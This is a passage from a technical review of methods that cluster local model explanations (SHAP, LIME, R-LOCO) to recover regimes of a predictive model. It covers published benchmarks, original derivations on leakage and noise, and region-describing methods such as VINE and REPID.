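With real models, researchers rarely know the correct groups. Schulz, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Clusters in Explanation Space*, therefore used datasets with several known classes. They merged the classes in each dataset into two, as if the dataset recorded only whether a patient was healthy or ill. They trained a random forest to tell the two apart and computed SHAP values for its predictions. They then tested whether hierarchical clustering could recover the original classes, once from the inputs and once from the SHAP values.

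The table gives adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the clusters match the hidden classes perfectly and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

| Dataset | Original classes | Clustering inputs | Clustering SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, 50 features | 16 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST, images of clothing | 10 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| UK Biobank, 164 measurements from brain scans | 4 age groups | 0.04 | 0.15 |
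| Cancer Genome Atlas, 60,498 gene expression values | 6 immune subtypes | 0.10 | 0.68 |

The average gain is 0.45, but the gain on the brain scans is only 0.11, possibly because the age groups were quartiles, arbitrary cuts in a continuous variable, whereas the cancer subtypes are distinct categories. Compressing the data to two dimensions before clustering did not help with the brain scans. With t-SNE, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, the score for SHAP values rose to 0.97 on the synthetic data but fell to 0.12 on the brain scans.

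The comparison favours SHAP values in one respect, because the random forest had learned from labels that separated some of the hidden classes from others, while clustering the inputs used no labels. This advantage is legitimate in practice, since a hospital that wants to find subtypes of a disease usually knows which patients have it. But the hidden classes are categories in the data, and the forest may use the same rule for two subtypes. A clustering that is faithful to the model should then merge them.

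*How to make the most of local explanations* (Escriva, Aligon and colleagues, 2023) also found that clusters of explanations did better than clusters of raw data. This held for several explanation methods, and even when the model's accuracy was low.

### SHAP clusters in different models

A simulation in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* comes closer to testing for regimes. Its 1,500 instances have ten features, and the first two largely determine the class. Instances belong to one class if both are positive, to another if both are negative, and to a third if the signs differ, which can happen in two ways. A two-dimensional map of the inputs showed no clusters, but the SHAP values of a boosted tree model formed four, one for each combination of signs.

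The paper then applies the procedure to 2,422 people who were healthy, mildly impaired or had Alzheimer's disease. The inputs contained two groups of healthy people, who differed in a gene variant associated with Alzheimer's. In the SHAP values, these groups merged because the variant contributed similarly to the prediction in both. The people with Alzheimer's formed three clusters. Two had almost the same average prediction, but for different reasons. In one, a clinical rating of dementia contributed 1.91 towards the diagnosis and a short test of mental function contributed 0.22. In the other, the contributions were 0.57 and 1.21.

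The same researchers later compared several kinds of model. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, trained a decision tree, a boosted tree model and a neural network on each of three datasets. In the simulation, all three models gave the same four main clusters. On the Alzheimer's data they did not. The decision tree's SHAP values clustered by leaf, those of the boosted trees formed subgroups within each diagnosis, and those of the neural network changed gradually from mild impairment to Alzheimer's. (The neural network could use only the 737 people with complete data, which may account for some of the difference.)

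Clusters that differ between models can still help explain each model, since the models may really follow different rules, but the differences are a problem for anyone who takes the clusters to be types of patient. The boosted trees produced three clusters of people with Alzheimer's in the 2025 paper and two in 2026, from the same data and with the same clustering algorithm. Lin and Fukuyama's suggestion that different treatments might suit different clusters goes well beyond the evidence, since the clusters reflect which cognitive test the model relied on and nobody has compared treatments between them.

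A different problem arose with images of handwritten digits. The neural network was the most accurate of the three models, at 98%, but its SHAP values formed clear clusters for only four of the ten digits. The boosted trees were 96% accurate, and their SHAP values clustered by digit. Lin and Fukuyama's explanation is that the network recognises strokes and curves wherever they appear, while SHAP scores each pixel. If the same stroke is a few pixels further left in another image, its scores appear in different entries of the vector. The two explanations can then be far apart even though the network may be following the same rule in both images, whereas explain-then-cluster assumes that the same rule produces similar explanations.

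### R-LOCO: clustering by loss of accuracy

Amoukou and Brunel argue that neither SHAP nor LIME is a good basis for finding regimes, because both give weight to features that the active formula does not use. They propose R-LOCO (Regional Leave Out COvariates), which measures how much worse a prediction becomes when a feature is missing.

R-LOCO starts from a table of instances $x_i$ and outputs $y_i$. To explain a target model, the analyst uses the model's predictions as the outputs and needs no further access to it. The method fits one model $\hat f_0$ to all features and, for each feature $j$, another model $\hat f_{-j}$ to all the others. The importance of feature $j$ for instance $i$ is the increase in squared error when the feature is left out, divided by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the outputs:

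$$\Delta_j(x_i)=\frac{\bigl(y_i-\hat f_{-j}(x_i)\bigr)^2-\bigl(y_i-\hat f_0(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

R-LOCO represents each instance as a vector of these importances and clusters the vectors. By default it uses affinity propagation, which doesn't need the number of clusters to be set in advance. The average importance of each feature within a cluster serves as the explanation for all its members. A new instance is assigned to the cluster whose members are closest to it in input space.

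Amoukou and Brunel prove that if a cluster lies entirely within one regime of a piecewise linear model, the importances of features that do not define the boundaries depend only on that regime's formula. A cluster can therefore be smaller than a regime without distorting these importances. If the cluster also contains instances from other regimes, the error in the importances grows in proportion to the share of those instances. However, R-LOCO computes importances from squared errors, which discard the sign, so it may not separate two rules that differ only in the direction of an effect.

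### Importance vectors for the switching function

For the switching function, the importances follow directly from the definition. Assume that the fitted models are exact, and leave out the constant $\sigma^2$. Take an instance with $X_6\le 0$, so that the output is $X_1+X_2$. Without $X_1$, the best prediction is $X_2$, because $X_1$ is zero on average. The error is $X_1$, which gives $\Delta_1=X_1^2$. Likewise, $\Delta_2=X_2^2$. Leaving out $X_3$, $X_4$ or $X_5$ changes nothing, so their importances are 0. Without $X_6$, either formula might apply, and the best prediction is the average of the two. Hence

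$$\Delta_6=\Bigl(X_1+X_2-\tfrac12(X_1+X_2+X_3+X_4)\Bigr)^2=\tfrac14\,(X_1+X_2-X_3-X_4)^2 .$$

Each squared feature averages $1/3$. In $\Delta_6$, the cross terms average zero, which leaves $\tfrac14\cdot4\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. The other regime works the same way with the two pairs of features exchanged, so the centroids are

$$C_{X_6\le0}=\bigl(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0,\tfrac13\bigr),\qquad C_{X_6>0}=\bigl(0,0,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,\tfrac13\bigr).$$

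An instance is closer to the first centroid if $\Delta_1+\Delta_2>\Delta_3+\Delta_4$. This rule recovers the regimes perfectly, since one side of the inequality is always zero. It doesn't involve the importance of $X_6$, which is the same on average in both regimes.

The three example instances have these importances:

| Instance | Δ1 | Δ2 | Δ3 | Δ4 | Δ5 | Δ6 | Nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
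| a | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | X6 ≤ 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | X6 > 0 |
| c | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | X6 ≤ 0 |

Each of the three instances is closest to the centroid of its own regime. But a is still closer to b, at a distance of 0.31, than to c, at 1.11, because importances vary a great deal within a regime. Amoukou and Brunel start from the centroids of the true regimes, as they do in their analysis of input clustering, whereas k-means has to find them.

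An original calculation suggests that this is not guaranteed. The total variance of the importance vectors is 0.478. Dividing them by regime removes 0.111 of it, while dividing them by whether $\Delta_6$ exceeds 0.64 removes at least 0.129. With $K=2$, k-means can therefore achieve a lower variance by separating instances where the switch matters a lot from those where it matters little. The true regimes are still a stable solution, because no instance changes cluster if k-means reaches them.

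In Amoukou and Brunel's experiment, k-means with two clusters correctly identified 98% of the locally important features, perhaps because of its starting positions or because the fitted models were not exact. With 4, 8 or 20 clusters, it identified 96% or 97%, as one would expect from their theorem, but a user would have more explanations to read.

### The controlled comparison

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on the switching function and two harder models, with 50 runs. The second model has ten features and two regimes. $X_{10}$ determines whether the formula is $X_1+X_2^2+\sqrt{|X_3|}$ or $X_4+X_5^2+\sqrt{|X_6|}$. The third has two switches, $X_3$ and $X_8$, and therefore four regimes. Its formulas consist of products such as $X_1X_2$, so no feature in them has an effect by itself.

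The table gives what Amoukou and Brunel call the true positive rate. If the active formula uses $k$ features, this is the share of those features that a method ranks in its top $k$. The switches don't count.

| Method | Switching function | Second model | Interaction model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO with the true regimes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO, clustering importances | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
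| R-LOCO, clustering inputs | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| One global explanation (LOCO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The second and third rows give the most direct comparison of the two orders, because they differ only in what the algorithm clusters. Clustering importances is better by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. On the switching function, the average variance of importances within clusters was also lower, at 0.002 when importances were clustered and 0.012 when inputs were.

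Input clustering does better on the switching function than the calculation for k-means with $K=2$ suggests. It probably benefits from using more than two clusters, since many small clusters will lie mostly on one side of $X_6=0$. On the interaction model, neither kind of clustering comes close to the 0.94 that R-LOCO reaches when it is given the regimes. The importances would be adequate if the groups were right, so most of the loss comes from the clustering.

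The low scores for SHAP and LIME should be read with some caution. The test counts only the features in the active formula as correct, which is how Amoukou and Brunel define local importance, while SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the features.

Amoukou and Brunel also tested R-LOCO on real data about diabetes and Californian house prices, where nobody knows the true regimes. They set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error changed. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it was best at finding the three most important features, but another regional method, FDT, was slightly better at finding the next ones. This test suits R-LOCO, which also ranks features by their effect on the error. For comparison, they clustered SHAP values with the same algorithm and averaged them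 within each cluster. On the diabetes data, these group explanations did no better than the individual SHAP values.

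## When similar explanations do not mean the same rule

Explain-then-cluster treats similar explanations as evidence of a common rule. This mostly holds for the switching function but fails for simpler functions. One formula can produce explanations that fall into separate clusters, and two formulas can produce identical explanations. Even where exact slopes would reveal the regimes, the computed explanations may mix in inactive rules or contain too much random error. Calculations without a named source are original and follow from the definitions of the functions.

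### One rule, several clusters

The linear model $f=3X_1+X_2$, with both features independent and uniform on $[-1,1]$, applies the same formula to every input, so one explanation should be enough. The SHAP value of feature $j$ in such a model is $w_j(x_j-E[x_j])$, which here gives the vector $(3x_1,\,x_2)$. Clustering the SHAP values of a linear model therefore amounts to clustering the inputs after multiplying each feature by its weight.

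With $K=2$, k-means cuts the stretched axis at $x_1=0$, which removes about two thirds of the variance. The average explanations of the two groups are $(1.5,\,0)$ and $(-1.5,\,0)$. Increasing $X_1$ has the same effect on every instance, but a user could easily conclude from these averages that $X_1$ raises the output in one group and lowers it in the other. The averages are correct as contributions measured relative to the average prediction, but they aren't evidence of two rules.

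Gaps in the data make the false split look more convincing. Suppose half of a hospital's patients smoke, and a linear risk score adds 2 points for smoking and a little for each year of age. The SHAP value of smoking is 1 for every smoker and −1 for every non-smoker, so the explanations form two dense, well-separated clumps. HDBSCAN, like k-means, would report two groups.

The coefficients of a linear surrogate avoid this problem because the slopes of $3X_1+X_2$ are $(3,1)$ at every instance. Amoukou and Brunel cite Garreau and von Luxburg, who proved that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to its slopes. They also found that changing one of LIME's parameters can make an important feature's coefficient vanish. An analyst who has only SHAP values could divide each by $x_j-E[x_j]$ to recover the slopes of a linear model. However, this greatly magnifies errors when a feature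 is near its mean. If a feature is 0.01 from its mean, an error of 0.05 in its SHAP value becomes an error of 5 in the slope.

The case is less clear-cut in the simulation where SHAP values formed four clusters, one for each combination of signs of two features. Lin and Fukuyama generated the log-odds of the first class, relative to the third, from the single formula $4x_1x_2+4x_1+4x_2$ plus linear terms for the other eight features. The effect of $x_1$ is therefore $4+4x_2$, which changes gradually with $x_2$ and has no break at zero. The predicted class does differ between the quadrants, so the clusters correspond to distinct routes to a prediction, which Lin and Fukuyama call prediction archetypes. But the same formula for the log-odds applies in all four. Lin and Fukuyama also warn that UMAP, which they used to plot the SHAP values in two dimensions, can show false structure and divide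 data into too many clusters.

### Different rules, one cluster

Slopes have the opposite weakness. Consider a model with one feature and a jump:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x<0,\\ 2x+5 & \text{if } x\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

The model has two regimes, both with slope 2. If each explanation consists only of a slope, every instance gets the same number and clustering cannot separate the regimes. For $x$ uniform on $[-1,1]$, the best single line with slope 2 has an intercept of 2.5 and is off by 2.5 for every instance. Refitting the line to the merged group halves the root-mean-square error to 1.25 but raises the slope to 5.75, almost three times the slope in either regime.

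How much this merge matters depends on what the user wants to know. The slope of 2 correctly describes the effect of a small change on either side of zero. But someone who wants to raise a negative score needs to know about the jump.

A simple remedy is to include the intercept in the explanation, which gives $(2,0)$ for negative $x$ and $(2,5)$ otherwise. The analyst then has to decide how much weight to give the slope and the intercept, because the intercept is in units of the output and the slope is in units of output per unit of the feature. SHAP values separate the two regimes without this decision. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. This difference lies between −4.5 and −2.5 for negative $x$ and between 2.5 and 4.5 otherwise.

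Decision trees are an extreme case of the same problem. A tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its exact slope is zero almost everywhere, and clustering on slopes alone would put all the leaves in one group. LIME returns nonzero coefficients for a tree only because its samples fall in more than one leaf.

Amoukou and Brunel give a different example of two rules merging into one cluster. Their function is $f=X_2\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(X_1)$, which equals $-X_2$ when $X_1$ is negative and $X_2$ otherwise. If both features are symmetric about zero, the best prediction with either one left out is 0. The squared importances that R-LOCO uses are then $(X_2^2,\,X_2^2)$ in both regimes, so no clustering algorithm can use them to tell the regimes apart.

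They propose adding the signed residuals, meaning the output minus the prediction made without each feature. The vector becomes $(X_2^2,\,X_2^2,\,-X_2,\,-X_2)$ in one regime and $(X_2^2,\,X_2^2,\,X_2,\,X_2)$ in the other, which Amoukou and Brunel consider easy to separate. The two vectors do differ for any given nonzero $X_2$, but the clustering algorithm is not given $X_2$. It receives $(f^2,\,f^2,\,f,\,f)$, which depends only on the output, as three instances illustrate:

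| X1 | X2 | Rule in force | Output | Squared importances | With signed residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.6 | −X2 | 0.6 | (0.36, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.36, 0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | X2 | 0.6 | (0.36, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.36, 0.6, 0.6) |
| 0.5 | −0.6 | X2 | −0.6 | (0.36, 0.36) | (0.36, 0.36, −0.6, −0.6) |

The top two instances fall under different rules but have identical vectors, while the lower two share a rule but have different vectors. The repair therefore groups instances by the sign of the prediction. This grouping would help if $X_2$ were nearly always positive, but the derivation requires $X_2$ to average zero, so it must take both signs.

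SHAP has the same difficulty, since it divides the output equally and gives $(f/2,\,f/2)$ in both regimes. Slopes distinguish the regimes here, because they are $(0,-1)$ in one and $(0,1)$ in the other. Multiplying the residual for $X_2$ by the value of $X_2$ would also distinguish them, because the product is $-X_2^2$ in one regime and $X_2^2$ in the other.

### How inactive rules affect SHAP values

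The difficulties so far occur even when an explanation involves only the active rule. SHAP values often involve other rules as well. Amoukou and Brunel prove this for piecewise linear models with independent features, where each region $A_k$ is a box defined by an interval for each feature. Write $a_{l,k}$ for the slope of feature $l$ in region $k$. If feature $l$ plays no part in defining the regions, their formula simplifies to

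$$\phi_l=(x_l-E[X_l])\sum_k c_k(x)\,a_{l,k},$$

$$c_k(x)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{l\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\;P(X\in A_k\mid X_S=x_S).$$

The weight $c_k$ is the probability that the instance lies in region $k$ given only the features that arrive before $l$, averaged over all the orders in which the features could arrive. The weights add up to 1. With a single region, that region's slope gets all the weight, which gives the formula for a linear model. With several regions, the SHAP value combines the slopes of every region that is still possible, given the features before $l$, in at least one order.

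Suppose an instance of the switching function has $X_6\le0$. In half of the orders, $X_6$ comes before $X_1$, so it is certain which formula is active. In the other half, both formulas are equally likely. The active formula therefore has weight $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$ and the inactive one has weight $\tfrac14$, so $\phi_1=\tfrac34x_1$ and $\phi_3=\tfrac14x_3$. This is why instance a receives −0.1 for $X_3$.

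Leakage is worse in rare regimes. If one switch activates a regime for a share $p$ of instances, the SHAP values inside that regime give its formula a weight of $(1+p)/2$. For a regime that covers a tenth of the data, the weight is 0.55, and the remaining 0.45 goes to a formula the model is not using. Adding switches also lowers the active formula's weight. With three independent switches, each equally likely to be on or off, it is only 0.47.

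The three example instances show the effect on distances. In SHAP space, a is 0.54 from b and 1.51 from c, although a and c share a rule. With exact slopes, a was 2 from b and 0 from c.

K-means cannot recover the regimes from these SHAP values. Within each regime, every feature's SHAP value is positive as often as negative and averages zero, so the two regimes have the same centre. The total variance of the SHAP vectors is 0.5, and dividing the instances by regime removes none of it. Dividing them by the sign of the prediction removes 18%, so k-means would favour a split closer to one between high and low outputs. SHAP values that involved only the active formula would also average zero, so leakage isn't the cause.

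Taking absolute values before clustering gives the regimes different centres. The average absolute SHAP values of $X_1$ to $X_4$ are $(\tfrac38,\tfrac38,\tfrac18,\tfrac18)$ in one regime and the reverse in the other. Assigning each instance to the nearer centre misplaces about 6.5% of them. This error does come from leakage, because without leakage the assignment would make no mistakes. Absolute values also discard the direction of an effect, so they cannot separate two regimes that differ only in the sign of their effects.

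LIME also has a leakage problem. On the switching function, if LIME samples the features independently and weights the samples with a Gaussian kernel, the coefficients of $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal the weighted share of samples with $X_6\le0$, and those of $X_3$ and $X_4$ equal the remaining share. A wide kernel pushes both shares towards one half, their value in the global surrogate. A narrow kernel reduces the leakage for instances away from the boundary, but it leaves few samples with much weight, so the coefficients are noisier.

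Amoukou and Brunel scaled each instance's attributions to sum to 1, then measured how much went to features outside the active formula. On the switching function, the average was 0.12 for both SHAP and LIME and 0.02 for R-LOCO.

Leakage and cancellation may help explain why clustered SHAP values did no better than individual ones in Amoukou and Brunel's test on the diabetes data. They conclude that SHAP values contain too little information to identify the zones in which different features matter. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one dataset and a test that measured only how the error changed when they set the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked features to zero. For a user who can read only a few explanations, a group average that did as well as the individual explanations would be a success. However, R-LOCO's group explanations beat individual SHAP values on the same test, so grouping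 doesn't necessarily make explanations perform worse.

### Random error

Suppose that slopes are the right kind of explanation and contain no leakage, but the analyst has to estimate them from samples. Two regimes are equally common, and the slope of one feature differs between them by $d$. Each instance's estimated slope has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$. Even if the analyst knows both true slopes, the best rule is to assign each instance to the nearer one, which means cutting at the midpoint. An instance lands in the wrong group if its error exceeds $d/2$ in the direction of the other slope. The share of misplaced instances is therefore

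$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $d=1$ and $s=0.5$, this is $\Phi(-1)$, or about 16%.

The misplaced instances also distort the group explanations. K-means sorts instances by their estimated slopes, so overestimates tend to go into the group with the higher slope and underestimates into the other. In this example, the average estimated slopes of the two groups differ by 1.17, but the average true slopes differ by only 0.68 because 16% of each group comes from the wrong regime. A user would see a larger contrast than the one between the regimes. Recomputing each group's explanation from fresh samples removes the exaggeration but leaves the misplaced instances in the wrong groups.

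Pooling data before assigning instances to groups can reduce misplacements. Suppose the analyst combines the samples of four instances with similar inputs, estimates one slope for all four, and assigns them together. The standard deviation of the error falls by half, to 0.25, and the share of misplaced instances falls to $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%. With nine instances, the share falls to 0.13%. Averaging the explanations after clustering does not reduce misplacements, because the noisy estimates have already determined the groups.

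This calculation assumes that the pooled instances belong to the same regime. If one of the four comes from the other regime, the pooled slope shifts a quarter of the way towards the other rule, and the chance of misplacing the whole bundle rises back to 16%. Pooling therefore relies on the same assumption as cluster-then-explain, that neighbouring instances follow the same rule, though only for small neighbourhoods. Pooling also reduces only random error, so averaging four SHAP values that all contain the same leakage does not remove it.

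With several features, noise can determine how k-means splits the instances. If a second feature has the same slope in both regimes but its slope estimates have an error with a standard deviation of 2, the variance of those estimates is 4, all of it noise. The first feature's estimates have a variance of only 0.5, half of it from the difference between regimes, so k-means will split the instances along the second feature, and each group will contain about equal shares of both regimes. Dividing each coefficient by its standard error, which the local regression provides, would stop the noisier feature from dominating.

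### Unstable local explanations

In practice, the errors can be large. Amoukou and Brunel tested how LIME's results depend on its kernel width, using a random forest trained on a German credit dataset with 1,000 applicants and 20 features. They computed LIME coefficients for the test instances with a standard width, the median distance between instances, and again with half that width. A fifth of the coefficients changed sign. Clusters formed at one width might therefore look quite different at the other, and there is no known correct explanation to check them against. LIME's results also vary between repeated runs at the same settings, as Zafar and Khan found on medical data.

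*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues, which found that LIME, SHAP and gradient-based methods gave substantially different attributions for the same trained model. Practitioners had no reliable way to resolve the disagreement. Explain-then-cluster groups instances by their explanations, so the choice of explainer can also change the groups.

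Seppäläinen and colleagues argue that better sampling would not remove the instability, because it affects any method that uses simple models to approximate a complex one. Near a given instance, local linear surrogates with different slopes can often fit the target model's curved output about equally well. At a sharp peak, the output's slope is undefined. Two instances in the same regime can therefore receive different surrogates just because the procedure happened to produce a different one of several good fits for each.

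Their method, ExplainReduce, takes advantage of this ambiguity. If an instance has many acceptable surrogates, some of them probably fit many other instances too. ExplainReduce starts with a large set of local surrogates $g_i$, tests each one on every instance, and keeps a small set $S$. One version of the problem minimises the average loss when each instance uses whichever retained surrogate fits it best:

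$$\min_{|S|=K}\;\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\min_{i\in S}\,\ell\bigl(g_i(x_j),\,f(x_j)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction. Other versions maximise the share of instances that some retained surrogate fits within a set tolerance, or minimise the loss while keeping that share at or above a minimum.

Selecting surrogates by fidelity avoids several of the problems above because it doesn't use the distance between explanations. For $3X_1+X_2$, one surrogate fits every instance, so a second doesn't improve the fit. The lines $2x$ and $2x+5$ have the same slope, but each is off by 5 on the side of zero where the other applies, so with $K=2$ the procedure keeps both. In the sign example, it can also keep $X_2$ and $-X_2$ as separate surrogates.

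A surrogate can fit an instance by coincidence. In the switching function, the wrong formula comes within 0.1 of the correct output for about 7% of instances, because $X_1+X_2$ and $X_3+X_4$ sometimes have nearly the same value. This hardly affects the average loss, but an instance can get an explanation that names the wrong features. Testing the surrogate on altered copies of the instance, as Gao and colleagues do to measure generalised fidelity, makes such coincidences much less likely.

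### Clusters without distinct rules

K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, whether or not the model has that many regimes. If the two regimes in the noise example had the same slope, so that $d=0$, k-means with $K=2$ would still return two groups whose average slopes differed by 0.8. K-means also splits slopes that change gradually, even without noise. The slope of $f=x^2$ is $2x$, which changes steadily across $[-1,1]$, but k-means with $K=2$ splits the instances at $x=0$ into groups with average slopes of −1 and 1.

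The clearest published warning comes from a study that clustered models, not instances. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained the same kind of model many times on the same data to find out whether equally accurate models give different explanations. Bensmail computed an average attribution vector for each model and ran k-means on these vectors.

In one experiment, Bensmail fitted logistic regressions that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene expression. Each of 100 splits of the data had 100 models that differed only in the strength of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. K-means on the LIME vectors gave two groups in every split. On the SHAP vectors of the same models, it gave three groups in 56 splits, two in 19 and between four and six in the other 25. The explanations changed gradually with regularisation, and Bensmail points out that k-means will cut any such ordered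 path at a threshold. Bensmail therefore makes no claim about the number of groups.

The same data show how much LIME's random sampling adds to the differences. When genes were ranked with LIME, models from the same group shared 78% of their top 50 genes at strong regularisation and 62% at weak regularisation. With SHAP, which has no sampling error for logistic regression, they shared 93% and 95%. But SHAP still has the weakness seen in the linear example, where its values split a single rule in two even without noise.

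Each point in Bensmail's clustering was a whole model, so none of this measures how often explain-then-cluster finds false groups of instances. An analyst can check for false groups by fitting an ordinary linear model to the same inputs and the target model's predictions, then explaining the linear model and clustering the explanations using the same methods. The linear model has only one rule, so any groups must come from the inputs, the explanation method or the clustering algorithm.

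## Turning clusters of explanations into usable regions

Clustering the explanations produces lists of instances. A user still needs one explanation for each list and a description of the region of input space where that explanation holds. Either can be wrong even when the clusters match the model's regimes exactly. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

### Averaging and refitting

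An analyst using linear surrogates such as LIME's could fit one regression to the pooled samples of a cluster's members, as in the grouped objective, instead of averaging the members' explanations.

For instance $x_i$, let $z$ run over the altered copies, with a constant 1 added to each so that the coefficients $\theta_i$ include an intercept, and let $\omega_i(z)$ be their weights. Define

$$A_i=\sum_z\omega_i(z)\,zz^\top,\qquad b_i=\sum_z\omega_i(z)\,f(z)\,z .$$

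$A_i$ is the weighted second-moment matrix of the samples, which measures how far they spread in each direction. Without regularisation, the local fit solves $A_i\theta_i=b_i$. The pooled regression minimises the sum of the members' squared errors, so it solves the sum of their equations, $(\sum A_i)\,\theta=\sum b_i$. Replacing each $b_i$ by $A_i\theta_i$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{pool}}=\Bigl(\sum_i A_i\Bigr)^{-1}\sum_i A_i\theta_i .$$

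The pooled explanation is therefore an average with matrices as weights. It equals the plain mean $\bar\theta$ only in special cases, such as when all the $A_i$ are equal or all the members have the same coefficients. Otherwise the plain mean is less faithful to the pooled samples. Its squared error exceeds the minimum by

$$(\bar\theta-\theta_{\text{pool}})^\top\Bigl(\sum_i A_i\Bigr)(\bar\theta-\theta_{\text{pool}}).$$

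For example, a cluster might have two members, each with a single slope and no intercept. The first has slope 1 and $A=1$. The second has slope 3, and its samples are more spread out, so $A=9$. The plain mean of the slopes is 2, but the pooled slope is $(1+27)/10=2.8$. Using the plain mean for both members adds 10 to the squared error, while using the pooled slope adds 3.6.

LIME is unlikely to produce equal matrices because it centres the weights on a different point for each instance. The matrices are nearly equal only when the kernel is so wide that the weights hardly vary, in which case the explanations are barely local.

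Averaging a group's explanations can give a noticeably different line from refitting one to the group. Take the function $f=x^2$ on $[-1,1]$, which k-means splits at zero, and suppose the explanations in the right-hand group are exact tangents. The tangent at $m$ has slope $2m$ and intercept $-m^2$, so the average over the group is the line $x-\tfrac13$. Refitting gives $x-\tfrac16$. The slopes agree, but the average is too low everywhere because a tangent to this curve never rises above it.

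| Summary of the group on [0, 1] | Line | Share of variance of f explained |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tangents | x − 1/3 | 62.5% |
| Best single tangent | x − 1/4 | 86% |
| Refit to the whole group | x − 1/6 | 94% |

Averaging also makes explanations less sparse. If LIME limits each explanation to five features, averaging two explanations with no features in common gives one with ten. A refit can apply the five-feature limit to the whole group, but the formula above then no longer holds.

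Refitting also has limits. With exact SHAP values, it gives the same result as taking the plain mean. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the coefficients of a linear model whose inputs record only whether each feature is known. The regression that computes them exactly uses weights that depend only on how many features are known, so the matrices $A_i$ are the same for every instance and the refit reduces to an average. With LIME, refitting also uses samples from outside the group, so the result still depends partly on how the model behaves there.

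### Scattered groups and new instances

Amoukou and Brunel point out that a group formed from explanations can contain inputs that are far apart, which makes the group hard to describe. For this reason, Meng and colleagues require groups to occupy disjoint regions of input space.

A related problem is that a new instance has no explanation yet and therefore no group. The analyst could compute its explanation and find the nearest cluster in explanation space. With LIME this takes thousands of queries to the model, and the user then has a local explanation and less need for the group's. The options that need less computation all match the instance to a group by its inputs.

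One option is to choose the group whose centre, the average of its members' inputs, is nearest. Another is to copy the group of the nearest training instance, as DLIME does. R-LOCO compares distances to all the members of each group. Amoukou and Brunel's published formula adds up these distances, so it would nearly always select a group of ten over a group of a thousand. They presumably intend an average.

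The average has a bias of its own. For squared distances,

$$\frac1{|C_k|}\sum_{x_i\in C_k}\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2=\lVert x-\mu_k\rVert^2+V_k ,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of group $C_k$ and $V_k$ is its variance around that centre. The rule is the nearest-centre rule with a penalty for being scattered.

To compare the options, suppose clustering has perfectly recovered the regimes of two models, the switching function and the band model. The band model has the same inputs and formulas as the switching function, but it uses $X_1+X_2$ when $X_6$ is between −0.5 and 0.5 and $X_3+X_4$ otherwise.

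| Matching rule | Switching function | Band model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centre | All correct | No better than guessing |
| Average squared distance to members | All correct | Half correct |
| Nearest of 1,000 training instances | About 9 in 10 correct | About 5 in 6 correct |

The first two rows use exact centres and variances. In the band model, both groups are centred at the origin, so the nearest-centre rule cannot distinguish them. The average-distance rule assigns every instance to the inner band because that group has the smaller variance.

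Matching to the nearest training instance is the only one of the three rules that works for both models, but that instance is often not very near. The last row is a rough estimate from the typical distance between neighbours, which is almost 0.5 for 1,000 instances in six dimensions. This distance shrinks with the sixth root of the number of instances, so a hundred times as much data would only halve the errors. None of the rules gives the user a description of the region. GIME learns where each explanation applies, so it needs no matching afterwards.

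### Describing clusters afterwards: VINE

Another option is to keep the clusters and search for simple conditions that describe them. Britton's VINE (Visual Interaction Effects, 2019) does this for one feature at a time. It represents each instance by its individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots the model's prediction as that feature varies while the instance's other features stay fixed. The average of all the ICE curves is the partial dependence curve, a common global explanation.

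According to *REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022), VINE first clusters ICE curves with similar slopes. It then looks for the single threshold on another feature that best separates each cluster from the rest, and finally merges clusters with nearly the same threshold.

Because VINE finds each threshold separately, the regions can overlap. A threshold may also describe a cluster poorly. Herbinger and colleagues tested VINE on a random forest. In the training data, the slope of $x_2$ was 8 or 16 when $x_3=0$ and −8 or 0 otherwise, with the sign of $x_1$ determining which of the two values applied. With two clusters, VINE correctly separated the curves by $x_3$. With five, it merged the clusters into three groups, two of which still mixed curves of different shapes, so their averages represented neither shape.

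### Splitting the input space with trees

Herbinger and colleagues instead propose REPID, which considers only groups that a threshold can describe and chooses the threshold that makes the explanations within each group most alike. The groups are therefore the leaves of a decision tree.

REPID first subtracts each ICE curve's own mean, so that only its shape counts. For a set of instances $\mathcal N$ and grid values $t_1,\dots,t_m$ of the feature of interest, the objective is

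$$R(\mathcal N)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{i\in\mathcal N}\bigl(c_i(t_k)-\bar c_{\mathcal N}(t_k)\bigr)^2,$$

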